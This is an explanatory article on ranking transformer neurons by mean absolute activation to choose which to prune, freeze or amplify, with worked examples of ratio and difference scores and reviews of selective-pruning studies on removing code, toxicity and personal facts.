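# Ranking neurons by mean absolute activation to decide which parts of a network to modify

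## What is a neuron in a transformer, and why would anyone change only some of them?

Ranking neurons by mean absolute activation is a way to decide which parts of a trained language model to modify. A researcher who wants to delete or protect a skill runs sample text through the model and records the number that each neuron produces on each piece of text. A neuron's importance score is the average size of its numbers, ignoring their signs. The researcher then changes the neurons at the top or the bottom of the ranking and leaves the rest alone. The method takes little compute and needs no retraining. It is harder to establish whether the scores show which neurons matter for the skill, and most of the evidence comes from open models with up to about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so it may not carry over to the largest systems.

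### The feed-forward layer as a sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into small pieces called tokens and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer in turn updates these lists, which researchers call the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately.

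A plain feed-forward layer takes the running state x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, and passes each resulting number through a simple function s:

h = s(W x)

Each entry h_i is the activation of one neuron on one token. A common choice for s is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The layer then multiplies h by a second matrix. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, wrote that product out neuron by neuron:

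output = h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + … + h_n v_n

Here v_i is the neuron's output weight vector, which stays the same for every input, while h_i varies from token to token. The layer adds the whole sum to the running state, so a neuron can affect the model only by pushing that state along the fixed direction v_i, by an amount that depends on h_i. Dropping a neuron removes one term from the sum, as *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) notes.

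The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which likened the layer to a memory in which the input weights are keys that match patterns in the text and the output vectors are the values that a match retrieves. Geva and colleagues examined what the values contain. A model picks its next token by comparing the final running state with one vector per vocabulary item, and the same comparison can be applied to any output vector v_i. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one output vector favours "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Graduate students who annotated a sample of GPT-2's vectors could match 37% of the top-scoring tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. Although most of the top-scoring tokens remained unexplained, these findings help explain why people came to think of a neuron as a place where a model keeps a topic.

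Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. The same models have between 234 and 1,188 larger components, counting attention heads (the parallel sub-units of an attention layer) and whole feed-forward blocks.

Most current high-performing models use a gated layer instead of the plain one, according to *ExpertWeaver* (2026). In a gated layer each neuron has two sets of input weights, and its activation is a product:

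h = s(W_gate x) × (W_up x)

where the multiplication goes entry by entry. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions, among them SwiGLU, now the most common. Three weight matrices take more room than two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the model the same size. The error in predicting missing text still fell, from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636 with SwiGLU on a logarithmic scale. Shazeer had no explanation and put the success down to "divine benevolence".

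Gating leaves the sum over neurons unchanged but allows activations to be strongly negative, whereas a ReLU neuron's activation is always zero or positive. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains that a neuron with a negative activation subtracts its output vector from the running state. For example, SwiGLU applies the function s(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) to the gate value and multiplies the result by the value from the other input weights. If these values are 2 and −3, the activation is s(2) × (−3), or about −5.3.

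Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both a neuron's W_up weights and its output vector doesn't change what the neuron does. The sign of a gated activation is therefore a convention, with no meaning apart from the output vector. This is a decent argument for averaging absolute values, because positive and negative activations would cancel in a plain average, and a neuron with large activations of both signs could appear inactive.

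Attention layers have units similar to neurons. For each token, they compute a list of values, mix these lists across tokens, and multiply the mixture by an output matrix before adding it to the running state. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, call the entries before the mixing "value" neurons and those after it "pre-out" neurons. It is clearer to call both "attention units" and keep the word "neuron" for feed-forward layers. No function such as ReLU cuts off the negative side of attention units. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that the activations of most pre-out units are distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, though a minority have one or two peaks elsewhere.

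Papers use the word "neuron" differently. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) rank "neuron rows", which are single rows of any weight matrix in a transformer block, including the attention matrices. A row of the gate or up matrix belongs to one neuron, but a row of the matrix that holds the output vectors produces one coordinate of the layer's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes.

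### What people do to the neurons they choose

The simplest way to modify a neuron is to delete it. Pochinkov and Schoots removed programming ability from open models by setting the input and output weights of selected neurons to zero.

Freezing has the opposite aim, which is to preserve old abilities. The chosen neurons keep their weights while the rest of the model learns something new. This protection is limited, because a frozen neuron still takes its input from the running state. Aguilar (2026) stresses in *What Should We Freeze?* that training other parts of the model changes this input, so the neuron's activation can drift even though its own weights stay fixed.

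The opposite approach is to retrain only the chosen neurons. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained neurons whose activations help to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and froze everything else. On text-only models, they trained 0.4 million parameters on average, and the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training) fell from 44.5% to 1.1%. However, they selected the neurons using a small classifier rather than average activation.

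Amplifying a neuron means increasing its activation while the model runs, without changing the weights. Geva and colleagues raised the coefficients of ten output vectors in GPT-2 and cut the toxicity of its text by almost half. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) describes amplifying neurons that respond to one language, either by replacing the activation with the highest value the neuron reaches on the sentence or by adding that value to the activation. *CANS* (2026) gives each neuron its own multiplier, after estimating how much scaling the neuron would change the target behaviour and how much it would disturb the model's general ability.

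The last use is to shrink a model rather than change its behaviour. Engineers do this by storing its numbers in fewer bits. *Low-bit Model Quantization for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a scheme that gives important layers or channels more bits than the rest. Another survey, *Neural Network Quantization for Microcontrollers* (2025), reports that researchers have searched language models for important parts as small as single weights.

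Researchers change only some neurons to reduce cost and side effects. Pochinkov and Schoots cite estimates that several older methods for making a network forget cost 2% to 9% as much as training it again, which is a great deal of money for a large model. They ran all their own experiments on a single graphics card. Behrouzi and colleagues object that ordinary safety training updates broad regions of a model and reduces some of its general capabilities. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) updated only those modules of a code-writing model that contain neurons specialised for a programming language. This beat LoRA, a standard, efficient method that trains small add-on matrices, with fewer updates and much less loss of earlier skills.

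All of these methods assume that an ability is located in a specific part of the model. Chang and colleagues use "localisation" to mean identifying the components of a model that are responsible for a certain behaviour. If an ability is spread thinly over most of a model's neurons, a small selection will miss most of it, and a large selection will include neurons that other abilities depend on.

### The data behind a score, and the test of it

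Researchers compute activation scores on a sample of text, called calibration data, and the scores depend on that text. The sample is often small. Eswar and colleagues used 128 passages of at most 128 tokens each, and Aguilar used 12 short English prompts with 268 token positions in all.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific ability. It takes two datasets: a forget set, which represents the ability to remove, and a retain set, which represents the abilities to keep. In one of Pochinkov and Schoots's experiments, the forget set was computer code and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text. About a tenth of the Pile is code, so they first removed everything labelled as GitHub. In another experiment, they compared Python with programming languages in general and found the two abilities harder to separate. The choice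 of datasets in effect defines the skill. For example, a neuron that responds to curly brackets would count as a coding neuron if the retain set were novels, but might not if it were mathematics papers.

Researchers test whether a neuron matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value, and measuring what changes. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a dataset; *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used 20,000 samples and computed a separate average for each position in the text. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation from a run on a different, randomly chosen input.

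The choice of replacement value can matter a lot. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B, which had predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 50% when they replaced the activations with means, to 48% with zeros, and to between 18% and 27% with activations taken from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Resampling from nonsense is unusually harsh, so these results may not apply to resampling in general. But some of the damage from an ablation can come from feeding the later layers an odd value, not just from losing what the unit contributed.

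Zero can also be an odd value to set a neuron to. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) examines this for pairs of inputs, one true and one false. Suppose a neuron has activation 5 on the true input and 3 on the false one. The midpoint, 4, favours neither. Zero is four units below the midpoint, while the "false" value is only one unit below, so zeroing the neuron to erase the distinction pushes it well past "false". Zero is neutral only if the midpoint is zero, and according to the paper this is seldom true of neurons specialised for a task. The choice of value doesn't always change the conclusions, however. Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations using mean activations instead and reached the same ones.

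### Four claims that one ranking cannot settle

Suppose a neuron comes near the top of a ranking for some task. People tend to conclude one or more of the following, and the later sections test each:

1. The neuron is active on the task.
2. It is active only on that task.
3. The task needs it.
4. It is the best place to make the change.

Mean absolute activation directly measures how active a neuron is on a task, provided the calibration data represents that task. However, high activity does not show that a neuron is specific to the task. A neuron that responds to every comma is active on almost any text task. To claim that a neuron is active only on one task, a researcher needs a second dataset for comparison, and the claim then applies only to what that dataset covers.

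Saying that a model needs a neuron is a different kind of claim, because it concerns what would happen without the neuron. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compares two rankings of the same attention units. One scores each unit by how well its activation predicts whether an input is network-related or ordinary. The other scores each unit by how much the log-probability of the correct answer drops when the unit is removed. Only the second ranking uses the model's output, and the two can disagree.

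A task may also need components that are not specific to it. Li and Subramani identified a set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks for each of six tasks. On most tasks, removing the task's own set hurt performance more than removing random components of the same number and kind. But removing the other tasks' sets hurt nearly as much. The difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding the sets and 5.4 with another. Single neurons were more specific to their tasks.

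Changing a component can also be enough to produce an effect without being necessary for it. Eswar and colleagues made models refuse hateful and criminal requests by zeroing selected rows. Two selection methods picked largely different rows, and both worked, so neither set can be indispensable, and the researchers don't claim that either is. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the refusals, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to remove an ability permanently, because the model may still have another way to do the same thing.

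The best neurons to modify depend on the intended change. A neuron that is essential to one skill can be a poor choice for deletion because other skills need it too. An engineer deciding how many bits of precision to give each neuron would have even more reason to protect that one. Finding where a model stores a fact also doesn't necessarily help anyone edit it. Chang and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023), who argue that success in localising a fact is uncorrelated with success in editing it.

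## How does mean absolute activation rank neurons?

For a neuron n whose activations on the T tokens of a dataset D are z_1 to z_T, the mean absolute activation is:

I_abs(D, n) = (|z_1| + |z_2| + … + |z_T|) / T

Pochinkov and Schoots define this score and three others. Frequency is the share of tokens on which the activation is above zero. The root mean square is the square root of the average squared activation, which gives large activations more weight. The standard deviation measures how much the activations vary around their average.

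In an invented example of how these differ, a steady neuron has an activation of 1 on each of ten tokens, while a bursty neuron has an activation of 10 on one token and 0 on the other nine.

| Statistic | Steady neuron | Bursty neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 1 | 0.1 |
| Mean absolute activation | 1 | 1 |
| Root mean square | 1 | 3.16 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 3 |

The two neurons tie on mean absolute activation. Frequency favours the steady one, and the other two statistics favour the bursty one.

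### Why distance from zero?

Pochinkov and Schoots use distance from zero to measure how much a neuron contributes, mainly because zero is the default value of most activations. The activations of feed-forward neurons cluster around zero, and they cite a finding that in BERT, an early Google language model, more than 80% of inputs activate fewer than 10% of these neurons. They therefore assume that a neuron at zero carries no information, and that it moves away from zero when the text contains something relevant to it. They justify the standard deviation with an argument from information theory, which is that a neuron that takes many different values can transmit more information than one stuck at a single value.

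The assumption also suits their way of deleting neurons, which sets the activation to zero. If a neuron is already at zero most of the time, deleting it changes little except on the tokens where it was active. The steady neuron above violates this assumption because its standard deviation is 0, the lowest possible score, yet zeroing it would change the layer's output on every token.

Zero is a natural default for ReLU neurons but a less clear one for attention units, whose activations often have a heavy tail or a second peak. Pochinkov and Schoots did not use frequency for attention units because those activations can also be negative. The same objection applies to gated neurons. Their sign is only a convention, so reversing it could turn a frequency of 30% into 70% without changing the model's behaviour.

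Averaging activations without taking absolute values can also cause problems. *UnAct* (Muizz, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) removed classes from image classifiers by repeatedly weakening the units with the highest average activation on images of the class. This worked on a network with ReLU units, where the plain average and the mean absolute activation are the same. It left the class almost intact in a vision transformer, which uses GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that allows small negative values. Most neurons in the transformer's late layers had a negative average, so the selected group could include some of them. Weakening such a neuron moved its average up towards zero, which raised its score, and the method selected it again in every round. Absolute values would prevent this loop, but the method might still have failed, because scoring only the positive part of each activation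 also prevented the loop and did not remove the class. The researchers attribute the deeper problem to the output weights, which activation statistics don't measure.

Pochinkov and Schoots made mean absolute activation their default because it performed well most reliably, although the choice of statistic sometimes mattered little. Yao and Gultepe (2026), in *SPQ*, also chose it after comparing it with mean squared activation when shrinking Llama 2 7B. The two statistics led to only slight differences in how well the smaller model predicted text.

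A method can also combine these statistics. *PPU-Bench* (2026) describes MANU, an unlearning method for models that process both images and text, which adds up the mean absolute activation, the frequency, the root mean square and the variance (the square of the standard deviation). For the bursty neuron, the sum is 1 + 0.1 + 3.16 + 9, or about 13.3, and variance makes up more than two thirds of it. Because variance grows with the square of the activations, it will tend to outweigh the other three wherever activations are large.

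### Comparing two datasets

Muizz and colleagues, who score units on the forget images alone, acknowledge that a unit responding to every class would score high too. Relative scores address this by bringing in a second dataset. Pochinkov and Schoots divide one importance score by the other:

ratio score = forget score / (retain score + ε)

Pochinkov and Schoots delete the neurons with the highest ratios. The constant ε (epsilon) keeps the ratio finite when a neuron is silent on the retain set, and their definition does not specify its value. MANU uses the same ratio with its summed statistic. Pochinkov and Schoots also considered the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. They rejected it because it takes a lot of computation and because a large divergence doesn't show whether a neuron's activations vary more or less on the forget set.

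Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, subtract instead of dividing. They wanted to shrink models specialised in mathematics or code without losing the speciality, so they compared a target dataset with "distractors", which were reading-comprehension questions and everyday dialogue. Each dataset supplied 800 prompts. The score is a standardised difference:

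S(n) = (target mean − distractor mean) / (σ + ε)

Both means are averages of absolute activations, σ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activity over all prompts combined, and ε is 0.000001. A neuron with a positive score is more active on the target task. Here the researchers delete the lowest-ranked neurons, since the target is the skill they want to keep. They left mathematics out of the distractors for the code models, and code out of those for the mathematics models, because earlier work suggests the two skills share structure.

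Siam and colleagues' score is similar to Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size that *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses to find neurons that distinguish original prose from AI-written text. Cohen's d divides by the spread within each group, whereas σ also includes the gap between the groups. With 800 target and 1,600 distractor prompts, this caps the score at about 2.1, which compresses high scores but barely changes their order. A bigger difference is that *Atomic Literary Styling* ignores the sign of d and ranks neurons by its absolute value, so a neuron that is unusually quiet on original prose can rank as high as one that is unusually active.

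### Four neurons and five rankings

Suppose four neurons have the following mean absolute activations on forget and retain text.

| Neuron | Forget | Retain | Difference | Ratio, ε = 0 | Ratio, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.998 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3 | 2.903 |
| C | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 | 20 | 0.198 |
| D | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.491 |

Neuron A ranks first by raw forget score, although it is just as active on the text whose abilities the researcher wants to keep. D ranks first by plain difference. C ranks first by the ratio without ε, although it is barely active on either dataset. Setting ε to 0.01 raises C's denominator from 0.0001 to 0.0101 and lowers its ratio from 20 to 0.198, so B ranks first instead.

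Changing ε alone can put any of the four neurons first. C ranks first when ε is below about 0.0006, B from there to 0.48, D from 0.48 to about 1.54, and A above that. As ε grows, the retain score matters less, and the ranking approaches the raw one. A paper that reports a ratio score without the value of ε has therefore not fully specified its ranking.

Standardising the difference changes the order once more. If σ were 0.5 for B, 0.001 for C and 2 for D, their scores would be 1.2, 1.9 and 0.4. A's score would be 0 whatever its σ. C would rank first again, because an ε of 0.000001 is far too small to lower its score much.

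Siam and colleagues point out a flaw in their own score. If one neuron has a mean activation of 0.5 on the target and 0.8 on the distractors, and another has 0.1 and 0.4, the difference is −0.3 for both. The two neurons get the same score if their spreads match, although the first is five times as active on the target task. A neuron with 0.6 and 0.9 can score lower than one with 0.2 and 0.4, and so be pruned first. The researchers think losing many such moderately useful neurons explains part of the damage from heavy pruning. The ratio would separate both pairs (0.625 against 0.25, and 0.67 against 0.5), but apart from the effect of ε, it gives the same value to a neuron at 5.0 and 5.0 as to one at 0.01 and 0.01.

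### Which tokens count, and how much

Studies differ in which tokens they average over. Siam and colleagues score only the prompt tokens. *Revealing the Parallel Multilingual Learning within Large Language Models* (2024) counts only the tokens the model generates, partly because prompts of very different lengths would distort the comparison. *H-Neurons* (2025), which looks for neurons linked to false answers, scores the answer tokens separately from all the others, on the hypothesis that activity on filler words reflects general language processing.

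These choices can change what a score measures. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) examines how a vision-language model assesses hazards and compares two token positions. A classifier using first-layer activations reached a balanced accuracy of 0.661 at the first answer token (guessing gives 0.25), but did no better than guessing at the last prompt token. The answer token already encodes the answer, so a ranking based on activations there would partly reflect that answer. The paper concludes that each ranking needs a fixed rule for which positions to use.

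The format of the text also affects which neurons rank highest. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied models that send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks. Their score combines squared activations with the length of the output vector and the weight the model gives to each block. Two samples of multiple-choice text on the same subject shared 67% of their top neurons on average, and two samples of free-form text shared 61%. The overlap between the two formats was only 35%. A researcher who wants to stop a model from writing essays on a subject may therefore delete the wrong neurons if they were scored on quiz questions.

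Software that processes several texts at once pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If a 10-token prompt is padded to 100 tokens, an average that includes the padding takes 90% of its data for that prompt from dummy tokens. Siam and colleagues mask out the padding. Kim, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning*, exclude both padding and end-of-text tokens. Pochinkov and Schoots drop the last token of each text, which has no next token to predict.

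Averaging over all tokens can also give long texts more weight than short ones. If a neuron averages 4 on a 10-token prompt and 1 on a 90-token prompt, its mean is 1.3 over all tokens but 2.5 if each prompt counts equally. Siam and colleagues average within each prompt first, mainly to save memory, and call this a practical compromise. As a result, their σ measures variation between prompts and misses variation between tokens within a prompt.

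Some tokens produce large activations across a whole layer and can dominate the average. *GLASS* (2025) therefore divides each token's list of activations by its overall length (the square root of the sum of squares) before taking the mean absolute value. Kim and colleagues normalise in the same way but then take a root mean square. For example, a layer might have two neurons whose activations are 30 and 40 on one token, and 4 and 3 on each of two others. The raw means are 12.7 and 15.3, so the second neuron ranks higher. After normalisation, the activations are 0.6 and 0.8 on the first token, and 0.8 and 0.6 on the others. The means become 0.73 and 0.67, so the first neuron ranks higher.

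### One ranking for the network, or one per layer

Mean absolute activation tends to grow with depth. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports that it is low in the shallow layers, rises through the middle and is highest in the deep ones, following a similar curve for every subject tested. A raw ranking across the whole network will therefore place deep neurons higher for reasons that have little to do with the subject. Eswar and colleagues nonetheless rank neurons from all layers together for every score they compare, including mean activation. Depth affects the ratio less, since a layer's general scale appears in both the numerator and the denominator. But ε does not scale with the layer, so a value of 0.01 barely changes the ratio of a neuron with a retain score of 5 and halves that of one with a retain score of 0.01.

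Ranking within each layer avoids the problem but requires deciding how many neurons to take from each. In *SelectInfer*, Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues (2026) take the same share from every layer, as do Siam and colleagues. But Siam and colleagues found that neurons favouring the distractors predominate in early layers and neurons favouring the target in middle layers, so an equal cut is likely to remove some target neurons from the middle layers while sparing distractor neurons in the early ones.

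Yao and Gultepe use the layer averages to set the share cut from each layer, cutting the most from the least active layers. Suppose three layers average 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the largest allowed cut is 30%. Scaling linearly between the extremes gives cuts of 30%, 27% and 0%. Scaling by logarithms gives 30%, 15% and 0%, because 0.1 is halfway between 0.01 and 1 on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic rule gave them the best balance between speed and quality.

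A similar problem of scale arises when one ranking has to cover several datasets. Zhou and colleagues tried two rules. The first adds up a neuron's scores over all domains, which lets domains with large activations dominate. The second divides each score by the layer's total for that domain and keeps the neuron's highest result. Adding preserved more performance in five of six models when they removed half the neurons, but the normalised rule did better in five of six when they removed a tenth.

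### Scoring once or after every cut

Deleting neurons changes the input to every later layer, so the original scores gradually go out of date. Pochinkov and Schoots usually delete 2% of the feed-forward neurons, rescore the remaining ones, and repeat this up to 50 times. They rescore partly because other parts of a model sometimes take over the function of a deleted part, and a new round of scoring can find them. Scoring only once did slightly better for the first few cuts, though the difference was close to statistical noise. In later cuts with this method, coding performance strangely improved as they deleted more supposed coding neurons.

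Muizz and colleagues weaken units over up to 20 rounds. A weakened unit's score usually falls, which lets other units move into the top group, so repeating the process mostly spreads the edit over more units.

Scores can also go out of date while a model writes. *Prompt-prompted Adaptive Structured Pruning for Efficient LLM Generation* (2024) found that the same neurons tend to activate relatively strongly on all tokens of a text, but that the top neurons differ a lot from one text to another. Its method therefore scores neurons on each prompt and uses only the highest-scoring ones to write the reply. Kim and colleagues found that this method works poorly for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Their method updates the selection every 20 tokens and keeps each neuron's highest score so far.

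### Why the method is cheap

All these statistics need only forward passes, the computation that turns a model's input into its output. Scores based on gradients also need backward passes, which work back from the output to estimate how much each part of the model affected it. In Eswar and colleagues' comparison, one gradient-based method used 16 backward passes per input.

Computing the mean takes little memory, because a program can update the average after each token and discard the activation. If m is the average so far and z is the activation on token number t, the new average is m + (|z| − m) / t. *FearCaut-Qwen* tracks means and variances this way. Storing every activation of 300,000 neurons over 100,000 tokens would take 30 billion numbers, whereas four running totals per neuron take 1.2 million.

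Kabakibo and colleagues took 5 to 5.5 hours on one data-centre graphics card to run about 44 million tokens through models with 3 billion parameters. At that speed, the 100,000-token sample that Pochinkov and Schoots use would take under a minute, and 50 rounds of scoring on both a forget set and a retain set would take a little over an hour.

The amount of text needed for a ranking probably depends on the score. Eswar and colleagues ranked the parts of an 8-billion-parameter model by mean activation on just 8 passages, and the result was almost identical to the ranking from 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994). A stable ranking can still fail to show which parts matter, however. Pochinkov and Schoots tried between 1,000 and a million tokens and found that larger samples made their deletions more precise, probably because ratios are sensitive to small errors in the denominator. For example,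 Neuron C has a retain score of 0.0001. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, one additional activation of 10 would double that score and cut the neuron's ratio from 20 to 10.

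## Can deleting the top-ranked neurons remove one skill and spare the rest?

Pochinkov and Schoots devised the ratio score for selective pruning, their method of removing skills from trained models. They showed that deleting high-ranked neurons can damage one ability far more than others. The size of this difference depends on the model and the two abilities being compared, and later researchers found that deleting a tiny share of the neurons sometimes left a model producing nonsense. Further training may also restore a deleted ability, but the original study did not test this.

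### Removing code from four families of models

The main experiment used OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. After each of the 50 cuts of 2%, Pochinkov and Schoots measured how often the model predicted the right token in code and in general text.

In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is in effect choosing between, rose 64-fold on code and doubled on general text. The deletion was very selective, but doubling a model's perplexity on ordinary text makes it much worse.

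To compare smaller models, they took the largest gap between the two accuracy losses at any of the 50 steps, in percentage points:

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

These figures are from the best stopping point for each model and don't show how much general accuracy it had lost by then. Still, deleting neurons worked much better than deleting whole attention heads in every family except Pythia. On a more lenient measure of accuracy, the gaps after 20 steps were 39 to 66 points for neurons and 15 to 19 points for heads.

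Pythia is also the only one of the four families trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. Abilities were easier to separate in the families trained with dropout, the opposite of what Pochinkov and Schoots had expected. They had thought dropout would spread each ability over more neurons, but now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised. If so, adding dropout to attention units during training might make those easier to separate too. The evidence is thin because only one family lacks dropout, and the families also differ in training data and design. A proper test would train the same model with and without dropout.

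How cleanly deletion removes a skill also depends on which skills are being separated. Python was hard to separate from other code, but image classifiers lost the ability to recognise birds with little harm to other classes. When the task was reversed, so that the aim was to forget general text and keep code, mean absolute activation was no longer the best score for neurons, and some rankings of attention units did worse than random deletion.

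It is also unclear what the models lost. Predicting the next token of a program takes some knowledge of programming and familiarity with indentation, brackets and common keywords. Pochinkov and Schoots ask whether deleting the neurons removes knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in that format, but leave the question open.

### Small cuts that work, and some that break the model

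Smaller deletions were enough to make models less toxic. In GPT-2 Large, deleting 6.5% of the attention units reduced the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier method, which trains a model further on toxic text and then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original model, reduced the share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same rise in perplexity. The two methods look about equally good, though Pochinkov and Schoots quote the older figures and could not reproduce their starting point exactly.

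In Llama 2 7B, deleting 0.5% of the neurons and 0.5% of the attention units reduced toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only slightly, from 33.6% to 33.0%. But a second deletion of the same size reduced the MMLU score to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000. Deleting attention units alone never caused this collapse.

Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second cut included a few "critical neurons" with very large activations, and that removing them disrupted the step that rescales the running state before each layer. The ratio score doesn't prevent this, because it can rank a neuron high even when its activations on the retain set are very large, as long as they are larger on the forget set.

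The cleanest results came from an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Selective pruning cut its accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell from 89.8% to 89.4%. A model retrained from scratch without rockets reached 90.1% on those other classes. For mushrooms, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3.0%. Pruning also reduced the success of a membership inference attack, a method for detecting whether a picture was in the training data. Its success rate on rockets fell from 98.6% to 3.8%, close to the 3.2% for the retrained model. Selective pruning kept more accuracy on the remaining classes than five other unlearning methods. But a class of pictures is a much narrower target than a skill like programming.

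An independent test on language models was less encouraging. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) applied selective pruning to Gemma and Llama models, using school maths problems and short Python tasks. The pruning could remove maths skill and keep coding skill. But when they tried to remove coding and keep maths, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only 0.01% of their neurons (35 in a model with 350,000).

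Li and colleagues suggest that coding and maths share neurons. This would explain why maths performance drops, but a complete breakdown after deleting so few neurons looks more like the loss of critical neurons in Llama 2. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Li and colleagues instead propose two methods that leave all the neurons in place. One shifts a neuron's value towards its usual range on the retain data whenever the value looks more typical of the forget data. The other checks whether a layer's activations as a whole resemble the forget data and, if so, replaces the answer with "Your query is not valid." On most tasks, the second method cut performance on the unwanted skill by over 80% and on other skills by less than 10%. However, it only filters the model's answers, so the skill is still in the weights.

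### Cutting the least and the most specific neurons

Siam and colleagues ran the experiment in both directions on their Qwen2.5 maths and code models, first deleting the neurons least specific to each model's speciality. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and the last column shows the effect of fine-tuning the most heavily cut models on the same skill.

| Model | Intact | 10% cut | 20% cut | 35% cut | 35% cut, fine-tuned |
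| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, 7B | 94.47 | 92.19 | 85.67 | 57.85 | 73.84 |
| Maths, 1.5B | 84.0 | 82.11 | 68.92 | 22.37 | 51.25 |
| Code, 7B | 85.37 | 79.27 | 65.85 | 43.29 | 68.29 |
| Code, 1.5B | 62.80 | 45.12 | 32.93 | 6.71 | 31.10 |

Then they deleted the most specific neurons instead. The models nearly failed after deleting about 5% and solved nothing after about 10%, whereas the 7B maths model had kept nearly all of its ability after losing the bottom tenth of the ranking.

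Siam and colleagues also deleted two random sets of neurons for each size of cut. This preserved more of the skill than deleting the most specific neurons, but always less than deleting the least specific ones. Two draws give little idea of how much random cuts vary, but the result held for all four models. The random sets matched the chosen neurons only in number, so the top tenth might matter because its neurons have large activations or large weights rather than because they are specific to maths.

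The distractor tasks give good evidence of some specialisation rather than a general breakdown, which would have ruined the models' everyday dialogue too. Deleting the top tenth of neurons left answers to reading-comprehension questions and everyday dialogue relatively close to the originals, while deleting the least specific neurons changed those answers most. But the researchers measured how similar the answers were to the intact model's, not whether they were correct. They also tested the same two kinds of text they had used to compute the scores, so the results don't show what happened to the models' other abilities.

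Heavy cuts also caused endless repetition. In the 7B maths model, a 30% cut raised the share of answers that repeated endlessly from 0.45% to 99.7%, yet the model still solved 68.69% of the problems. It usually reached the answer and then failed to stop, which a simple stopping rule can fix. In other cases, which were more common with larger cuts, the text became nonsense before any answer appeared. One possible reason for the repetition is that the scores came only from prompt tokens, so they could easily miss neurons that help end an answer.

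The results on code are less certain than those on maths because they come from a single run on 164 problems, which gives a sampling error of about 4 percentage points for scores near 50%. After fine-tuning, the small code model did better with a 15% cut (51.22%) than with a 5% cut (48.78%), but that four-problem difference could easily be chance.

### Removing facts about people

Researchers have also used selective pruning to delete facts. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, developed MANU to remove invented personal profiles that models had learned through fine-tuning. After unlearning with older methods, models often could not answer a question about a fact when it came with a picture, but could still answer when it was in text alone.

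MANU's original scores are more complicated than the plain statistics *PPU-Bench* describes. Three of the four compare a neuron's activity on images paired with text to its activity on text alone, so a neuron that is equally active on both scores zero on those three. This seems an odd choice for a method meant to erase facts that both kinds of question can elicit.

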